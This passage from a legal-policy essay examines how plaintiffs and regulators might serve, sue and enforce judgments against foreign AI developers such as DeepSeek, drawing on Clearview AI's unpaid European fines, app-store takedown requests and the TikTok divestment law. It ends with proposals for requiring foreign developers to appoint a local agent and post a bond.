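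*Fuld* doesn't help state officials who sue under state law. If Florida's attorney general sued a Chinese developer in Highlands County, he would still have to show that the company had directed its conduct at Florida. The D.C. Circuit has held that *Fuld* does not apply to Washington, D.C.'s local courts, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*.

### Can anyone deliver the papers?

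A court normally cannot proceed until the plaintiff has served the defendant (formally delivered the papers). Greece's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and sent the notice through the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a consular document from September 2024 records that no Clearview representative came to collect it. Italy's consulate also tried and got no reply.

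An American plaintiff could have served Clearview through its registered agent. The European regulators had to rely on diplomats, partly because the Hague Service Convention, the main treaty on delivering legal papers abroad, covers only civil and commercial cases, and a government fine is arguably neither.

A plaintiff who sues DeepSeek in the United States can serve it through the Hague Service Convention, but this can take more than a year. She has the papers translated into Chinese and sends them to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges for a local court to deliver them. China has objected to service by post, and the convention lets it refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security. If she has made reasonable efforts to get confirmation of delivery and at least six months pass without it, the American judge may enter judgment anyway. In an urgent case,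 the judge can issue a temporary order without waiting.

Many plaintiffs ask to serve Chinese companies by email, and federal judges disagree about whether the Hague Service Convention allows it. In 2022 a judge in New York ruled that the company behind the song "Baby Shark" could not use email to serve Chinese sellers it accused of trademark infringement.

A company with an American subsidiary is much easier to serve. In *Volkswagen v. Schlunk* (1988), the plaintiff served the German carmaker through its American subsidiary, which Illinois law treated as its agent. The Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention did not apply, because no papers had to leave the country.

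### Can anyone enforce the order?

France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview about €100 million in total. Solomon found that the company had paid none of it by April 2025. Clearview has no known assets in the EU to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines. One Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, decided not to fine DeepSeek because she could not have enforced the penalty in China.

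Private plaintiffs have done much better against Clearview in the United States. In 2022 the company settled a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups had brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law, agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies nationwide. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gave the victims a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million on paper. The stake was a compromise because Clearview could not afford a large payment. Still, unlike the European regulators, the plaintiffs had a private right of action and a court that Clearview could not ignore.

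An American plaintiff who wins against DeepSeek would have to enforce the judgment in China if the company had no American assets. The two countries have no treaty on recognizing each other's judgments. Chinese courts can still recognize an American judgment on the basis of reciprocity, if American courts would do the same for a Chinese one. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment, noting that a federal court in California had earlier enforced a Chinese judgment against an American helicopter maker. Chinese courts have recognized a few others since.

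Chinese judges can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the plaintiff did not serve the defendant properly, so a plaintiff who used email to save a year might win in California but be unable to collect in Hangzhou. They can also refuse to enforce damages that far exceed the loss, or a judgment that would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. An American order to stop training a leading Chinese model would surely fall into that last category.

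Foreign courts are most likely to enforce awards of compensation for a proven loss and least likely to enforce fines and injunctions. That is a problem for laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which provide for fines that only an attorney general can seek.

European regulators and campaigners are now pursuing Clearview's people and customers. The Dutch regulator has warned organizations in the Netherlands that using Clearview could bring large penalties, and it has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who it says could face jail, particularly if they travel to Europe. noyb argues that prosecutors already cooperate across borders over stolen bicycles. The threat may worry executives who travel to Europe, but nothing suggests that the United States would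 extradite them to Austria.

### Once the weights are public

If a plaintiff overcame all four obstacles and a judge ordered DeepSeek to withdraw a dangerous model, DeepSeek could close its chatbot and delete the weights from its own website. But the order would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and had no further dealings with DeepSeek.

Each copy of the weights is complete, so one surviving copy can replace all the others. If 10,000 people have the weights, then even if judges made 9,900 of them delete their files, the remaining 100 could put the model back online the same day. A user can also alter the model or remove its safeguards, which makes it hard to tell which order covers it.

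The same problem affects privacy law. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* explains that removing one person's data from a language model may require the developer to delete or retrain the whole model. If the developer has published the weights, somebody would also have to delete every copy. The commissioner concludes that a person's objection must take effect before training begins.

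Before a model is released, a court order could still prevent the harm, but a federal judge will probably call a safety plaintiff's claim of danger speculative because nobody has misused the model yet. After the release, the plaintiff may be able to prove the danger, but an order will no longer help. The plaintiff's best chance is to sue after one model has been misused and before the developer releases the next. If criminals have used a developer's published model to attack hospitals, for example, the hospitals can cite those attacks as evidence of a substantial risk and ask the judge to stop the release of a more capable model.

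A judge would also have to consider the benefits of publishing the weights before granting such an order. Researchers can examine the model, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to Hangzhou.

Damages remain available after a release, at least in principle, but the plaintiff would still have to prove causation and collect the money.

### Going through Apple, Google and the cloud

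When the developer is out of reach, plaintiffs and regulators turn to the companies between it and its users. On May 6, 2025, Kamp, the Berlin data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending Germans' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply. On June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to review such notices promptly but lets them decide what to do (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

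Apple and Google refused to block the app, and it stayed in their stores even though Kamp had strengthened her legal case. By the end of 2025 her office was preparing a complaint through the companies' own appeal procedures. If that failed, the office could take the dispute to an outside body, whose decision would not bind the companies either.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this procedure makes Apple and Google judge complicated privacy disputes, and that one EU country might treat an app as illegal while another allows it. These objections are fair, and a binding order that Apple could appeal would be better for everyone, including DeepSeek, because a court would then decide whether the data transfers were lawful.

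South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek in February 2025. Engadget's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek AI over privacy concerns* reports that the company established a local presence there on February 10 and within a week agreed to suspend new downloads while it worked with the privacy regulator. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. TRT World's *DeepSeek faces global heat as South Korea pauses app download* reports that the suspension did not affect people who already had the app or used DeepSeek on a computer. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used DeepSeek on their phones in one week of January.

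The United States has used its power as a customer to restrict DeepSeek. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, including apps built on its models, according to *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026). The order doesn't depend on any power over DeepSeek because it tells American agencies what they may use. But *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that other companies' products are hard to track, and private use remains legal.

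Each intermediary controls only part of the supply.

| Who must act | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | New downloads of the app | The website, and apps already on phones |
| Cloud companies | Copies of the model on their servers | Copies on other servers and private computers |
| Websites that host weights | New downloads from those sites | Existing copies, and downloads elsewhere |
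| Chip sellers | Some future training | Training on chips already delivered or bought elsewhere |

A plaintiff can sue the developer and hope that the intermediaries respond to the ruling, or she can sue the intermediaries themselves.

If the plaintiff sues only the developer in federal court, she must show that the intermediaries would predictably respond, as the fuel producers showed about carmakers in *Diamond*. The developer would point out that Apple and Google refused Kamp's request. She could answer, probably correctly, that a regulator's notice is much weaker than a court's judgment, but she would need evidence.

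If a plaintiff sues Apple or a cloud company, a court order would bind that company directly, but she needs a legal claim against it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack accused social media companies of aiding the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else. A cloud company that rents computers to all customers would make the same argument. A company that kept hosting a copy of a model after learning that criminals were using that copy to attack hospitals would be in a weaker position.

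Redressability also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that 60 percent of American use of a dangerous foreign model runs on three large cloud services, and a judge orders all three to stop hosting it. If half of those customers move to other hosts and the rest switch to a safer model, total use falls by 30 percent. Accidents caused by careless businesses might fall by about as much, which would benefit a plaintiff who fears an accident. Deliberate attacks might hardly fall, because a criminal has good reason to run the model on his own machine.

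Intermediaries respond most reliably when a statute threatens them with large penalties. In 2024 Congress passed a law forbidding app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per American user, or $850 billion for the app's 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app the next day. But only the attorney general could enforce the law, so private parties could not sue under it when President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Both companies restored the app in February after being assured that they would not face penalties.

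### A local agent, or no market

The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to accept legal papers, and would bar those that refuse from the American market.

Appointing an agent would largely solve the problem of service, because the plaintiff could deliver the papers to an address in, say, Delaware, and the Hague Convention would not apply. Congress could also make the appointment count as consent to personal jurisdiction. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a similar condition, a Pennsylvania law that required out-of-state companies registered to do business there to accept suits in its courts. *Fuld* gives Congress even more freedom.

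Appointing an agent for service of process does not solve the problem of enforcement. If DeepSeek hires a law firm to accept legal papers, a plaintiff can serve the company within a week, but the appointment gives her no assets to seize if she wins.

The GDPR already requires most foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview never appointed one, and the Garante found that DeepSeek had not either. The usual penalty for not appointing one is another fine that regulators cannot collect. Companies that do appoint a representative would probably have cooperated anyway, and South Korea's experience with DeepSeek fits that explanation as well as any other.

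Enforcement against foreign developers therefore depends mainly on the threat of exclusion from the American market. That threat is strong against a developer that sells subscriptions to Americans, since app stores, cloud hosts and payment companies can cut it off, but weak against one that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States. Exclusion also has to be enforced, and experience with the TikTok law suggests that Congress should not leave this to the attorney general alone. Congress could let people injured by an excluded model sue an American company that knowingly continued to distribute it.

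American customs law offers a better example than an agent requirement alone. A foreign company that imports goods in its own name must have both a resident agent and a bond, so that the government can collect unpaid duties. Congress could likewise require a foreign developer to post a bond or buy American insurance before offering a powerful model in the United States. If the bond were $50 million, the 200 Lakeside patients whose operations the hospital canceled could collect up to $250,000 each without going to China. The bond would not cover a catastrophe, but the developer would have money at stake that an American court could collect.

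The rules could hurt people who pose little danger. A French graduate student who publishes a small model for free cannot afford an agent and a bond, and might block American users instead. Publishers would also argue that the First Amendment protects weights as speech. Congress could limit the duty to models above a high computing threshold, as SB 53 does, and to companies with substantial worldwide revenue. Foreign governments could copy the requirement and demand bonds from American developers. That might be a fair exchange for Hillcrest's counterparts abroad, who now have to pursue American companies as Greece has pursued Clearview.
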